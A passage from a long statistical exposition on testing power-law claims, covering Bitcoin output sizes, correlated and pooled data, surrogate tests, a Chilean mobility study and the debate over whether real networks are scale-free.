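| 600,000 (Oct 2019) | 6,202 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 33.5 | +2.0 | +5.4 |
| 700,000 (Sept 2021) | 6,242 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 5.3 | +2.5 | −2.7 |
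| 800,000 (July 2023) | 7,633 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 28.7 | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| 900,000 (June 2025) | 45,780 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 47.8 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

The total gains cannot be negative, so a positive gain alone is not evidence against a power law. To see how large the gains would be under a true power law, Baquero and Menezes fitted the same rivals to 99 synthetic samples with power-law tails. The largest gains were 3.8 nats for the lognormal, 3.6 for the stretched exponential and 4.7 for the power law with cutoff. For the lognormal, 99% of the gains were below 2.2, close to the 2.7 that theory predicts for independent values and a fixed threshold. When the tail values within a transaction were strongly dependent, the largest gains were between 4.8 and 6.2.

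Four of the 24 observed gains lie within these ranges: all three at height 200,000 and the gain for the power law with cutoff at height 700,000. The other 20, from 9 to 1,460 nats, are well outside them. Baquero and Menezes caution that ranges from 99 simulations have no known error rate, so a gain just above the largest simulated one would not be decisive.

To compute the held-out scores, they divided the transactions into five parts, chose the threshold and fitted the models on four, and scored the models on the fifth, repeating this so that each part was the test set once. The lognormal and the stretched exponential predicted better than the power law at all eight heights, and the power law with cutoff did so at seven. Even at height 200,000, where the total gains could have come from a power law, all three rivals predicted better in four of the five parts.

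The failure at height 700,000 shows why prediction is a useful check. The sample there included an output of 163,011 bitcoins, the largest in the sampled data. With it, the fitted exponential decay set in at about 27,000 bitcoins, compared with 880 to 1,330 at six other heights. The power law with cutoff still predicted better in four of the five parts, so its loss in the fifth must have outweighed those gains. The fifth was probably the part with the giant output, to which a cutoff near 1,000 bitcoins would give almost no probability. The Bayesian criterion would not have revealed the problem, because it requires a gain of 4.4 nats for 6,242 values and the power law with cutoff gained 5.3.

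Held-out scores have limits too. Baquero and Menezes drew the candidate thresholds from the whole sample, so the test parts were not completely unseen. The samples from the eight dates also share many outputs that remained unspent between dates, so the eight results are not independent.

It is much less clear which rival fits best. In direct comparisons, the power law with cutoff fit clearly better than the lognormal at heights 300,000 and 400,000, but there was no clear difference at the other six heights. Baquero and Menezes also gave both models thresholds of their own at heights 500,000 and 900,000. The bootstrap test rejected both models at both heights, so they describe the rivals as better than the power law but not adequate.

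A tie with the lognormal can look like support for a power law that is clearly wrong. When Baquero and Menezes tested all outputs created in the 10,000 blocks up to height 200,000, including those already spent, c was 1.03, so the best lognormal reduced to the power law and R was zero. But the KS distance was 23 times the typical synthetic distance, and a power law with cutoff fit about 400 nats better.

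The models differ far more in their extrapolations than in how well they fit the data. Between block heights 300,000 and 900,000, the fitted power laws had exponents below 2 and predicted between about 3 and 204 outputs that were each larger than the entire supply of bitcoins in the ledger. The lognormal predicted fewer than one such output at every height except 300,000, where it predicted 14. Yet its advantage over the power law on held-out data was never more than 0.01 nats per value.

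## When observations are dependent or mixed

The bootstrap test, the likelihood ratio and the usual standard errors all assume that each value is an independent draw from a single distribution. Real data often break this assumption. One earthquake sets off others, neighbouring cities affect each other's growth, and grammar limits which words can follow which. Altmann thinks the assumption fails in virtually every complex system of interest. Data can also come from many sources with different distributions. Either problem can make a test reject a true power law, and a mixture of sources can look like a power law even when none of the sources follows one.

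### Why correlated data fail the test

Gerlach and Altmann (2019) point out in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* that the standard test jointly examines whether the values follow a power law and whether they are independent. A small p-value is evidence that at least one of these hypotheses is false, but it doesn't identify which one.

To show the consequences, they generated sequences of 100,000 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 whose long-run distribution is an exact power law with α = 1.5. At each step, the program proposed a new draw from the power law with probability 1%, and otherwise a value within five of the current one. An acceptance rule then kept or discarded the proposal so that the long-run distribution stayed exact. Each sequence therefore stayed in one region for about 100 steps before jumping elsewhere. The standard test at the 5% level rejected the power law for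 nearly all the sequences.

The KS distance of the correlated data shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it does for independent data, but it is larger at the same N. The synthetic sets in the bootstrap contain independent values, so they lie closer to their fitted curves. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both distances shrink at the same rate.

The estimated exponents also varied much more between sequences than they would for independent data, and their average was biased. If only one value in m is effectively independent, the formula (α̂ − 1)/√n gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of √m.

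### Thinning the data

Gerlach and Altmann propose a remedy in three steps, which the analyst repeats many times:

1. Shuffle the sequence and pick n values at random.
2. Run the usual fit and test on these n values, for many choices of n.
3. Estimate the correlation time τ, the number of steps after which two values are effectively independent, and use the result for n = N/τ.

They estimate the correlation time τ from the autocorrelation, which measures how closely values a given number of steps apart resemble each other. τ is the smallest gap at which the autocorrelation is statistically indistinguishable from that of shuffled copies. For the artificial sequences, τ was 407, which leaves 245 effectively independent values. With that many values or fewer, the test rejected the power law in 5% of cases, as it should.

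They then tested four real data sets. An earthquake's magnitude is a logarithmic measure of its energy, so an exponential distribution of magnitudes corresponds to a power-law distribution of energies.

| Data | Law | Number of values | Result with all values | Result after thinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes in Southern California | exponential distribution of magnitudes | 59,555 | rejected | not rejected |
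| Gaps between uses of "the" in *Moby Dick* | stretched exponential | 14,042 | rejected | not rejected |
| Words in *Ulysses* | power law by rank | 264,971 | rejected | uncertain |
| Links between parts of the Internet | power law by rank | 215,440 link ends | rejected | rejected |

An analyst can use this method without knowing the exact correlation time. For the earthquakes, rejections became common once n passed about 1,000. The data therefore refute the law only if earthquakes more than about 100 events (roughly 20 days) apart are independent. The estimated correlation time was 791 events, so Gerlach and Altmann conclude that the data do not refute the law.

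Thinning by a correlation time of 791 leaves only about 75 of the 59,555 values. The KS distance must then exceed about 0.13 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.004 for the full sequence. The thinned test can therefore miss a large departure from the law. In data with very long memory, the correlation time approaches the length of the sequence and the test can no longer reject anything.

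The Internet result is harder to interpret. A network has no natural order, so they created one by following links from the current vertex half of the time and jumping to a random link otherwise. The correlation time depends on this choice. They also fitted ranks, and Corral and colleagues had shown that tests on ranks reject even exact power laws. Independent draws are also not a consistent model of a network. Every link has two ends, so the degrees must add up to an even number, but about half of all independent samples add up to an odd number. Thinning also does not help with the eigenvalues of a single matrix, because they do not form a sequence in time.

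### Surrogates that keep the likelihood

Thinning throws data away. Moore, Yan and Altmann (2022), in *Non-parametric power-law surrogates*, instead compare the full data with surrogates, which are artificial data sets that share chosen properties of the original. Their method works for whole numbers and uses the form of the power-law likelihood:

L(α) = C^N · (x_1 · x_2 · … · x_N)^(−α).

Under a power law with any exponent, two samples of the same size are equally probable if their values have the same product. To make a surrogate, the program splits every value into prime factors, redistributes the factors at random among the positions in the sample, and multiplies the factors in each position. The values 6, 4, 5 and 1 have the product 120 and the prime factors 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5. One possible surrogate is 2, 1, 30 and 2. Its largest value, 30, is not in the original sample, whereas shuffling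 and ordinary resampling can only return observed values. If the threshold is above 1, each value keeps enough of its factors to stay above it.

The analyst doesn't have to estimate α, because at any given α the original data and their surrogates have the same likelihood. If the data are independent draws from a power law, the original is as probable as any surrogate, so a 10% test rejects a true power law in 10% of samples, whatever the sample size or test statistic. Moore and colleagues confirmed this in 10,000 simulated tests per setting. The ordinary bootstrap's rejection rate was close to 10% with the KS distance but far from it with some other statistics. On lognormal data, the bootstrap with the KS distance rejected the power law slightly more often than the surrogates did. With the mean and the maximum, the surrogates did as well or better, especially in small samples.

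The result can depend on the test statistic. For deaths in terrorist attacks, the KS distance gave no evidence against a power law with either method (p = 0.68 for the bootstrap and 0.94 for the surrogates). The mean gave p = 0.68 with the bootstrap but 0.027 with the surrogates. Attacks killed fewer people on average than a power law would predict for data with the same product, which could indicate a cutoff. Moore and colleagues ran many such tests without correcting for multiple testing, so this p-value is modest evidence.

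Two variants preserve correlations as well as the likelihood. One groups the values into size classes and preserves how often each class follows another. The other preserves the order of sizes within every short run of consecutive values. For this variant, the program starts from the original data, picks two values, such as 3 and 15, and replaces them with another pair that has the same product, such as 5 and 9, if the order within each run stays the same. It repeats this 100,000 times.

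For earthquake energies, tests using surrogates without correlations often rejected the power law. Both variants made rejections rare, as thinning did. For solar flares, surrogates that preserved the transitions from one flare to the next lowered the rejection rate for the KS distance and the maximum, but a test using a statistic sensitive to longer memory still rejected the model.

Clauset and colleagues obtained a p-value of 1.00 for the 1,711 largest flares. Moore and colleagues divided the same intensities by twice the threshold, rounded them to whole numbers, and obtained a bootstrap p-value of 0.008. Rounding probably caused the drop, because a continuous power law rounded to whole numbers is not an exact discrete power law near 1.

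### How pooling creates or hides a power law

Sources without heavy tails can produce a power law when an analyst pools them. Suppose that each source has an exponential distribution with survival function e^(−λx), and that the rate λ varies between sources according to a gamma distribution with shape k and scale 1/c. The survival function of the pooled values is the average of e^(−λx) over the sources:

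P(X ≥ x) = (1 + x/c)^(−k).

For large x this is a power law with α = k + 1, although every source has an exponential tail. A test that accepts the power law for the pooled data is correct, but the result gives no information about any single source. Pooling lognormal sources with different scales can have a similar effect over a limited range.

Pooling can also hide a power law. If a sample combines equal numbers of values from two exact power laws with a threshold of 1, one with α = 2 and one with α = 3, the slope of the pooled density on logarithmic axes is −2.67 at x = 1, −2.17 at x = 10 and −2.02 at x = 100. With enough data, the test rejects a single power law even though each source follows one. A higher threshold gives a better fit because more of the values above it come from the source with α = 2.

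### The mobility study

Ferres and Gonçalves examined a well-known case of possible mixing. The distances people travel look roughly like a power law with a cutoff. In 2008, González, Hidalgo and Barabási attributed this to individuals each making trips of widely varying length. Alessandretti and colleagues argued in 2020 that people move within nested areas, such as neighbourhoods and cities, and that trips within each area have a lognormal distribution. If so, the power law comes from pooling these lognormal distributions.

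The COVID-19 lockdowns in Chile cut long trips and left most local ones in place. If the heavy tail came from pooling trips at different scales, the lockdowns should have made it steeper. Ferres and Gonçalves measured 2.1 billion movements between phone towers by 4.4 million users. The pooled exponent rose from 1.66 before the lockdowns to 1.74 during them, as predicted.

They then showed that this comparison is inconclusive. When they reweighted the pre-lockdown users to match the travel ranges seen during lockdown, the exponent rose from 1.67 to 1.81 without any change in behaviour. The same reweighting shifted the exponent by 0.04 to 0.18 for simulated travellers who each followed a power law with cutoff.

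For 1,537 users with at least 300 trips, Ferres and Gonçalves compared the longest fifth of each user's trips with a pooled sample of the same size. Their test rejected a power-law tail for 52.9% of the individuals but only 16.7% of the pooled samples. Because the sizes match, sample size does not explain the higher rejection rate for individuals. Dependence could still contribute, since people repeat journeys. The 55 users with almost no repeated distances had a similar rejection rate of 51%, but this check covers only exact repeats. The study does not use the order of trips, so other dependence between one person's trips may remain.

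Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Of the users whose trips fitted a lognormal better before the lockdown, 78.7% stayed in that class, compared with only 36.9% of the power-law users. Ferres and Gonçalves conclude from this that the power-law class is fragile. But 60.9% of all users were in the lognormal class during the lockdown and 13.9% in the power-law class, so random reassignment would also produce a large gap. The power-law class was more persistent relative to those shares. The classes also depend on the threshold. Choosing it separately for each user by the KS rule gave the same class as the fixed 0.5 km threshold for only 43.6% of users.

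Ferres and Gonçalves also split the trips into four distance ranges, estimated a smooth density for each and added the four together. The sum matched the pooled data with an R² of 0.98. Any distribution, including an exact power law, would give a close match, because the ranges are pieces of the same data. When they fitted a lognormal to each range instead, the sum fitted the pooled data very badly. Across several ways of dividing the distances, the lognormal was the best fit in 11 of 23 within-range comparisons and the power law with cutoff in 12.

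Rounding changed the winner for the pooled trips. In this table, a negative log-likelihood ratio R favours the lognormal over the power law with cutoff:

| Rounding of distances | Trips left | Exponent | R | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,029,724 | 1.75 | −8,174 | lognormal |
| 0.5 km | 1,983,044 | 1.85 | −530 | lognormal |
| 1 km | 1,869,394 | 1.94 | +159 | power law with cutoff |
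| 2 km | 1,528,032 | 1.70 | −38,036 | lognormal |
| 5 km | 858,534 | 1.47 | −186,354 | lognormal |

The trips are the same in every row, so the changes come from the rounding and how the continuous formulas handle it. Ferres and Gonçalves treat the result at 1 km as an isolated exception, but even rounding to 0.5 km removed over 90% of the lognormal's advantage, and rounding to 5 km multiplied it by more than 20. R's size is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the movements themselves favour one family. When Ferres and Gonçalves moved the towers to a grid instead, the lognormal won at every grid size, but only narrowly at 1 km.

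In a sample of two million movements during the full lockdown, the 100 longest trips had only seven distinct lengths, and 40 of them were exactly 2,418.3 km. These lengths are distances between particular pairs of towers, so the extreme tail is discrete and contains far less independent information than 100 independent trips would.

### Counts as noisy measurements of rates

Pooling also matters when the data are counts. A word's count in a book is a noisy measurement of the rate at which the author uses it. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico, 2026; preprint, not yet peer reviewed) builds a model on the distinction between count and rate. Each component, such as a word or a species, has an underlying rate θ, and its count in a sample of N items follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ. A word with a rate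 of one in a million has an expected count of 1 in a text of a million words, but it has a 37% chance of not appearing and an 8% chance of appearing three or more times.

The distribution of counts therefore differs from that of the rates. Suppose the rates follow an exact power law with α = 2, down to values far below 1/N. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over the rates gives a probability proportional to 1/(n(n − 1)) for each count n of 2 or more. This exceeds the power law 1/n² by 100% at n = 2, 11% at n = 10 and 1% at n = 100, so with enough counts, a test at a low threshold can reject the power law even though the rates follow it exactly. Increasing N helps because it raises the mean m of each count, and the relative noise in a count is 1/√m.

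Rates may also vary from one sample to the next. If Ω is the variance of a component's rate divided by the square of its mean, then the variance of its count across samples is

Var(n) = E(n) + Ω · E(n)².

The first term is Poisson noise and the second comes from real variation in the rate. On logarithmic axes, the slope of variance against mean rises from 1 to 2 and passes 1.5 where E(n) = 1/Ω, so the curves for components with different Ω bend at different points. When researchers plot these components together, they often see an approximately straight line with a slope between 1 and 2, known as Taylor's law. Allegri and colleagues argue that this power law is an artefact of pooling.

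To test this, they grouped components with similar values of Ω, and each group followed the formula. That agreement is nearly automatic because they calculated Ω from the same means and variances. In a better test, they estimated Ω from half of the samples and checked it on the other half. The values agreed for every data set except gene expression, which a simple power law also fitted better.

The model explains much less about heavy-tailed distributions of counts. Poisson noise alone does not create a heavy tail, since components with equal rates would have counts close to a common mean. Allegri and colleagues derive the rank law by assuming that the rates are heavy-tailed, but they do not explain why the rates have this distribution.

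The Poisson model also assumes that successive draws are independent. But words cluster within a text, and a latent may fire on several neighbouring tokens, which makes the counts noisier. A Poisson count with a mean of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. If the occurrences come in bursts of five, the standard deviation rises to about 22.

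## The dispute over scale-free networks

Network scientists call a network scale-free if the degrees of its vertices follow a power law. From 1999 on, many regarded this as a near-universal property of real networks. In 2018, two researchers applied the standard procedure to almost a thousand networks and concluded that scale-free networks are rare. Several groups disagreed, largely because they meant something different by "power law".

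### The claim of 1999

In 1999, Michalis, Petros and Christos Faloutsos reported a power law in the links between autonomous systems, the separately managed networks that make up the Internet. *Mathematical and Algorithmic Analysis of Network and Biological Data* (2014) gives their exponent as about 2.4. Also in 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported power laws in three networks and claimed more broadly that the pattern holds "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents" (quoted in Holme, *Rare and everywhere*, 2019).

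Barabási and Albert attributed the pattern to preferential attachment. In their model, new vertices link to existing ones with probability proportional to degree, which produces a density exponent of 3. Derek de Solla Price had reported a power law in citations in 1965 and proposed a similar growth model in 1976.

The idea suited the physics of the time, since power laws had been central to the theory of phase transitions in the 1960s and 1970s and later to the study of fractals (Quanta Magazine, *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks*, 2018). Within a few years, researchers had reported power laws in the World Wide Web, metabolic networks, telephone calls and sexual contacts, often because the data formed an approximately straight line on logarithmic axes. Newman's 2003 review, *The structure and function of complex networks*, lists these cases and notes that only the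 degree distribution is scale-free, because other properties of the same network can have a typical size.

The claim mattered because theorists had derived striking results for scale-free networks. In the simplest epidemic models, an infection spreads widely if its transmission rate along a link, divided by the recovery rate, exceeds ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean squared degree. If α is between 2 and 3, ⟨k⟩ is finite and ⟨k²⟩ is infinite, so the threshold is zero and even a weakly contagious disease can spread widely through an infinite network.

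In a finite network, the threshold is small but not zero. If degrees follow a power law with α = 2.5 from 1 up to a largest degree K, the threshold is 1/√K, which is 0.1 for K = 100 and 0.01 for K = 10,000.

A similar calculation explains why scale-free networks tolerate random failures. If vertices are linked at random apart from their degrees, a large connected cluster survives until the share of working vertices falls below 1/(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1). With α = 2.5, this threshold is 11% for K = 100 and 1% for K = 10,000. The review *Construction and analysis of protein–protein interaction networks* notes that the network is much more sensitive to the loss of its hubs, the vertices with the most links. Removing them sharply reduces ⟨k²⟩.

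### Early objections

Some researchers doubted the data. Many Internet maps came from traceroute, a tool that lists the routers a message passes on its way to a destination. A map built from a few starting points shows most links of routers near those points but misses links between distant routers on different routes. Lakhina and co-authors pointed out that this sampling bias can make the measured degrees vary widely even if the true ones do not. *Mathematical and Algorithmic Analysis of Network and Biological Data* notes that the bias can produce a power law even when every vertex has the same number of links.

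Other researchers questioned the fits. Holme thinks Jones and Handcock were probably the first to use statistical tests to refute a claim about a scale-free network, in a 2003 paper on sexual contacts. According to *The Analysis of the Power Law Feature in Complex Networks*, Tanaka argued that the degrees of metabolites within a module of a metabolic network follow an exponential distribution. In 2006, Khanin and Wit tested biological networks and found that their degree distributions differed significantly from a power law and that a power law with cutoff fitted better.

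The procedure that Clauset and colleagues published in 2009 gave critics a standard way to test power-law claims. In 2012, Stumpf and Porter argued that whether a distribution is heavy-tailed matters far more than whether a power law fits it. Holme writes that he had adopted this view by 2018, as he believes most of his colleagues had, so he was surprised when the dispute returned.

### Broido and Clauset's corpus and criteria

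*Scale-free networks are rare* appeared first as a preprint (Broido and Clauset, 2018) and then in a revised, published version (Broido and Clauset, 2019). Its data come from the Index of Complex Networks, an online catalogue. The preprint covers 927 data sets: 500 biological, 200 technological, 145 social, 67 from transportation and 15 from information networks. The published version covers 928.

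Many of these data sets have more than one degree distribution. A directed network has three, for incoming links, outgoing links and both together. If researchers recorded it at T points in time, it has 3(T + 1), three for each snapshot and three for the combined network. In the published version, the 928 data sets produced 18,448 simple graphs, which have one kind of unweighted, undirected link. Broido and Clauset discarded graphs with a mean degree of 2 or less, or of at least √n for n vertices, because they considered these too sparse or too dense to be scale-free. This left 3,662 graphs. A few data sets produced huge numbers of graphs, so Broido and Clauset reported results per data set.

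They ran the standard procedure on each graph, comparing the power law with four rivals, and then assigned each data set to categories based on the results for its graphs:

| Category | Requirement | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | no rival fits significantly better in at least 50% of graphs | 52% | 46% |
| Weakest | the bootstrap test accepts the power law (p ≥ 0.1) in at least 50% of graphs | 33% | 29% |
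| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 vertices in the tail | 24% | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with α between 2 and 3 in at least 50% of graphs | 11% | 10% |
| Strongest | Strong for at least 90% of graphs and Super-Weak for at least 95% | 4% | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 43% | 49% |

The preprint's abstract reports that 4% of networks show the strongest possible evidence of scale-free structure and 52% the weakest possible. The 52% is the share in the Super-Weak category. The category named Weakest had only 33%, or 29% in the published version. The published abstract omits the 4% and 52% figures. Holme's overview appeared alongside the published version but uses the preprint's figure of 57% for networks with some evidence, which is 51% in the published version.

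A network can be Super-Weak without resembling a power law, because the power law only has to tie with every rival distribution, and ties are common when the tail has few data points. By subtraction, about 22% of the published data sets are Super-Weak but not Weakest. For these, no rival did significantly better than the power law, but the power law failed the bootstrap test in more than half of the graphs.

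### Results by domain and against rivals

The results differ widely between domains:

| Domain | Not Scale Free | Super-Weak | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 63% | 33% | 19% | 6% |
| Social | 50% | 41% | 48% | 0% |
| Technological | 8% | 90% | 42% | 1% |

The biological networks with the strongest evidence of scale-free structure are mostly metabolic. No social network reached the Strong category, compared with 28% of technological networks. The share of social networks classified as Not Scale Free rose from 19% in the preprint to 50% in the published version. Many Facebook friendship networks were in the Super-Weak group in the preprint but are among those without evidence in the published version.

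These percentages depend heavily on which networks the corpus includes. Fungal and slime mould networks make up 28% of it, and all of them are Not Scale Free. They grow across a surface, so large hubs would be surprising. Without them, the Super-Weak share rises from 46% to 65% and the Weakest share from 29% to 40%, but the Strongest share rises only from 4% to 5%.

The technological group contains more than a hundred snapshots of the Internet, collected by the research organisation CAIDA. About half reached the Strong category, while the other half had only the weakest direct evidence. Either the Internet's degree distribution kept changing, or small differences between snapshots were enough to change its category.

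The rival distributions often fitted better than the power law:

| Rival | Power law better | Inconclusive | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| Lognormal | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Stretched exponential | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Power law with cutoff | impossible | 44% | 56% |

The exponential result most weakens the claim that scale-free networks are universal, because an exponential tail is not heavy. The fungal networks probably account for many of the cases where the exponential fits better.

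Broido and Clauset emphasise that the lognormal fits as well as or better than the power law in 88% of data sets. That share would be close to 100% even if every network followed an exact power law, because an unrestricted lognormal can always match a power law. Better evidence against the power law is that Vuong's test clearly favours the lognormal in 48% of data sets. The test rarely does so when a power law is true, so most of these networks probably have tails that bend downwards.

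### How the criteria affect the count

The requirement that α lie between 2 and 3 accounts for most of the drop from the Weak to the Strong category. About a third of the data sets have a median exponent below 2, and another third have one of 3 or more. In the preprint, Broido and Clauset removed the power law with cutoff from the alternatives, and the Strong share rose only from 10.6% to 11.4%. When they also removed the limits on α, it rose to 23%, close to the Weak share of 24%.

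The limits exclude Barabási and Albert's own model, whose exponent is exactly 3, although estimates from that model may fall below 3.

The percentage requirements also put directed networks at a disadvantage. In a directed network that grows by preferential attachment, incoming links follow a power law, but every new vertex may send out the same number of links, so the outgoing degrees have no tail. Because a single directed network has three degree sequences and the 90% rule requires all three to pass, a network whose outgoing degrees have no tail cannot reach the Strongest category.

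Broido and Clauset tested a looser rule that requires only one of a data set's degree sequences to pass. Under this rule, artificial directed networks grown by preferential attachment do reach the Strongest category, as do 18% of the real data sets, about four times the share under the stricter rule. The Super-Weak share rose only from 46% to 49%, so about half of the data sets still showed no evidence of scale-free structure.

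Their check for finite-size effects is incomplete. Real networks have a largest possible degree, so the power law may break off near it. The check drops the power law with cutoff from the rival models, so a network no longer fails because that model fits better. But the Weakest category and those above it still require a pure power law to pass the bootstrap test, so a network with a visible cutoff can still be excluded.

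### Barabási's reply

Barabási's *Love is All You Need* (2018) argued that the preprint fails conceptually and technically. *Scale-free networks* (2019) summarizes his essay as objecting that the search criteria fail elementary tests. The treatment of directed networks supports part of this objection, since the main scheme can exclude networks that grew by preferential attachment.

Barabási also compared the degree distributions of four networks, including the Internet and the protein interactions of yeast, with the Poisson distribution that purely random linking would produce. The Poisson curves clearly do not fit, which is good evidence that the networks did not form by random linking. But this does not favour a power law over a lognormal, because the comparison did not include a lognormal.

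Barabási also pointed out that within months of the 1999 model, researchers had extended it to explain why networks have different exponents, so the theory had never predicted one formula for all of them. He argued that power-law networks often deviate at low degrees and that analysts should ignore these deviations. Broido and Clauset's threshold already excludes such deviations, provided that the power law is exact above it.

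### Power laws as a limit

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, rejected that condition. They compared the search for exact power laws in real networks to expecting Newton's laws to produce clean results on Earth despite friction. In their definition, a degree distribution is a power law if it is regularly varying, which means that its survival function has the form

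P(X > k) = ℓ(k) · k^(−(α−1)),

where ℓ is a slowly varying function. A function is slowly varying if ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed t > 0. Constants satisfy this condition, and so does the logarithm. When x becomes ten times larger, ln x grows by a factor of 1.33 if x was 1,000 and by 1.1 if x was 10 billion. The factor ℓ can distort the distribution at any observed degree, but it has no effect on the exponent in the limit.

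Barabási and Albert's preferential attachment model, the best-known model of a scale-free network, satisfies the limit definition but never follows an exact power law. In its simplest version, the share of vertices with k links is 4/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)). This is 24% below the pure power law 4/k³ at k = 10 and 3% below it at k = 100.

Voitalov and colleagues estimated the exponent with the Hill, moment and kernel estimators from extreme-value statistics. All three estimate ξ = 1/(α − 1), and a second bootstrap procedure chooses how many of the largest values to keep. The estimates converge to the true value as the sample grows, provided the data are independent draws from a regularly varying distribution.

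They classed a degree sequence as a power law if all three estimates of ξ were above 1/4, which corresponds to α below 5, and as not a power law if any estimate was zero or negative. They called the remaining cases "hardly power-law" and described the limit of 1/4 as completely arbitrary.

They applied this rule to 115 networks with more than 1,000 vertices. Among undirected networks, 49% had power-law degrees. Among directed networks, 82% had a power law in their incoming or outgoing degrees, but only 24% had one in both. A rule that requires every sequence to pass, as Broido and Clauset's Strongest category does, would therefore exclude most of the directed networks.

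The limit of 1/4 admits many distributions that are not power laws in either sense. The true ξ of a lognormal is zero, but a lognormal with σ = 2 has a local value of about 0.5 at three standard deviations above the mean of its logarithm. The local value falls below 1/4 only beyond seven standard deviations, a point that only about one value in a trillion exceeds. Estimates from any real network with such degrees should therefore be well above 1/4, so the network would count as a power law. The rule also admits power laws with exponents between 3 and 5, for which ⟨k²⟩ is finite and the epidemic threshold does not vanish.

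Voitalov and colleagues argue that no test can settle whether data come from a regularly varying distribution. One of their example distributions is uniform between 1 and 2, except that 0.02% of the values come from a power law above 2. A sample much smaller than 5,000 will usually contain none of those values and look uniform. Another is a power law with α = 2 and a cutoff at 500, which is indistinguishable from a pure power law in samples of fewer than about 500 values.

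If new vertices attach to existing ones with probability proportional to k^1.15 instead of k, where k is the existing vertex's degree, the limiting degree distribution is not a power law. But with an average degree of 4, the distribution looks like one until the network has about 10^17 vertices. Nobody will ever observe a network that large, so data on degrees alone cannot distinguish the two models.

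### Testing a specific growth model

Artico, Smolyarenko and colleagues (2020), in *How rare are power-law networks really?*, avoided this problem by testing a narrower hypothesis. They asked whether the tail looks like that of Price's model, in which vertices attract links in proportion to their degree plus a constant w. If each new vertex adds m links, then

P(d) ∝ Γ(d + w) / Γ(d + 2 + w + w/m),

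where d is the number of incoming links and Γ is the gamma function. For large d, this approaches a power law with α = 2 + w/m, but at smaller degrees the formula allows a bend.

They simulated networks from the fitted model and compared each observed degree sequence with the simulated ones. Their version of the KS distance divides each gap between the distributions by a measure of how much that gap varies across simulations, so deviations among the largest degrees count as much as those elsewhere.

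The simulations also account for dependence between degrees. In Price's model, degrees are slightly negatively correlated, and their distribution varies less between networks than it would if they were drawn independently. The standard bootstrap therefore produces synthetic distances that are too large, which makes the test too lenient for such networks, so this kind of dependence cannot explain Broido and Clauset's rejections. Gerlach and Altmann found that strong correlations in a sequence have the opposite effect.

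Artico and colleagues also kept only degree sequences with enough data for an informative test. In their hardest case, the degrees follow the fitted model except that a share h of the tail is missing at its far end, and the test had to be able to detect this at least 80% of the time. With h = 1.5% and a tail starting at 10 links, the test accepted the model for 64% of sequences, all with exponents between 2 and 3.

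Artico and colleagues concluded that power-law networks are common, but their 64% acceptance rate covers only about 500 of the 4,482 sequences they took from Broido and Clauset's corpus. The other sequences had too little data in the tail to test, so the accepted ones make up about 7% of the total. For h = 10%, they could test slightly less than half of the sequences, and the acceptance rate hardly changed.

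The acceptance rate also overstates the share of true power laws. If the test had an 80% chance of detecting each sequence that departs from the model, a true share of about 59% would produce an acceptance rate of 64%. The test would detect smaller departures less often. The result also depends on starting the tail at 10 links, because the test rejected most sequences when the tail started lower. Ernst Wit co-wrote both this paper and the 2006 study that rejected pure power laws in biological networks. The two results are compatible because the later hypothesis allows a bend.

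### Finite-size scaling

Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, used a method from the physics of phase transitions. They assumed that a network with N vertices has the survival function

P(k, N) = k^(−(α−1)) · f(k · N^d),

where d is negative and f is a function that falls towards zero when its argument approaches 1. The power law then holds up to a degree proportional to N^(−d), beyond which large degrees become much rarer. If the formula is correct and one plots P · k^(α−1) against k · N^d, networks of different sizes should fall on the same curve.

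Usually only one version of a network exists, so Serafino and colleagues made smaller ones by randomly keeping a quarter, half or three quarters of the vertices. They averaged over 100 draws for each size and measured how closely the curves coincided, using only degrees above the threshold from the KS rule. They also estimated d again, measuring size by the number of links instead of vertices, because the two estimates should agree for a scale-free network.

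Serafino and colleagues classed 27% of 185 networks as strongly scale-free, 23% as weakly scale-free and 50% as not scale-free. Their collection contains only one or a few versions of each network, so the many fungal networks and Internet snapshots do not skew these percentages. The share of networks that were at least weakly scale-free was 77% for computer networks, 70% for biological networks, 31% for social networks and 17% for infrastructure networks. They also describe hyperlink networks as very often scale-free, but they classed 57% of them as not scale-free.

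In the networks analysed, d was close to −1/α, so the power law breaks off near degree N^(1/α), where N is the number of vertices. If the degrees were independent draws from a power law, the largest would be near N^(1/(α−1)). With α = 2.5 and 10,000 vertices, these formulas give about 40 and 460 links respectively, apart from constant factors. A cutoff this low would make many finite networks fail a test for a pure power law, even if the power law extended further in larger networks.

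The method correctly classified 98% of 1,000 simulated Barabási–Albert networks as strongly scale-free and the other 2% as weakly so. It rejected a lognormal with σ = 0.8, but more lognormal networks pass as σ grows, because the method can hardly distinguish them from power laws at ordinary network sizes. It also requires only ln N vertices in the tail, or about 9 for a network of 10,000, while Broido and Clauset's Weak category requires 50.

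Randomly deleting vertices is also a questionable substitute for observing a network at an earlier stage of growth. The sizes differ only by a factor of four, and Serafino and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare sizes spanning orders of magnitude. In *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks*, Smith, Kim and Walker (2021) applied the newer statistical tests to biochemical networks and, in contrast to Serafino and colleagues' biological results, found few that were scale-free.

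### Exact power laws and limiting ones

The four counts differ less than their authors' conclusions suggest:

| Work | What counts as a power law | Data | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broido and Clauset | an exact power law above a threshold in at least half of a data set's graphs | 928 data sets | 29% |
| Voitalov and colleagues | three estimates of α, all below 5 | undirected networks among 115 | 49% |
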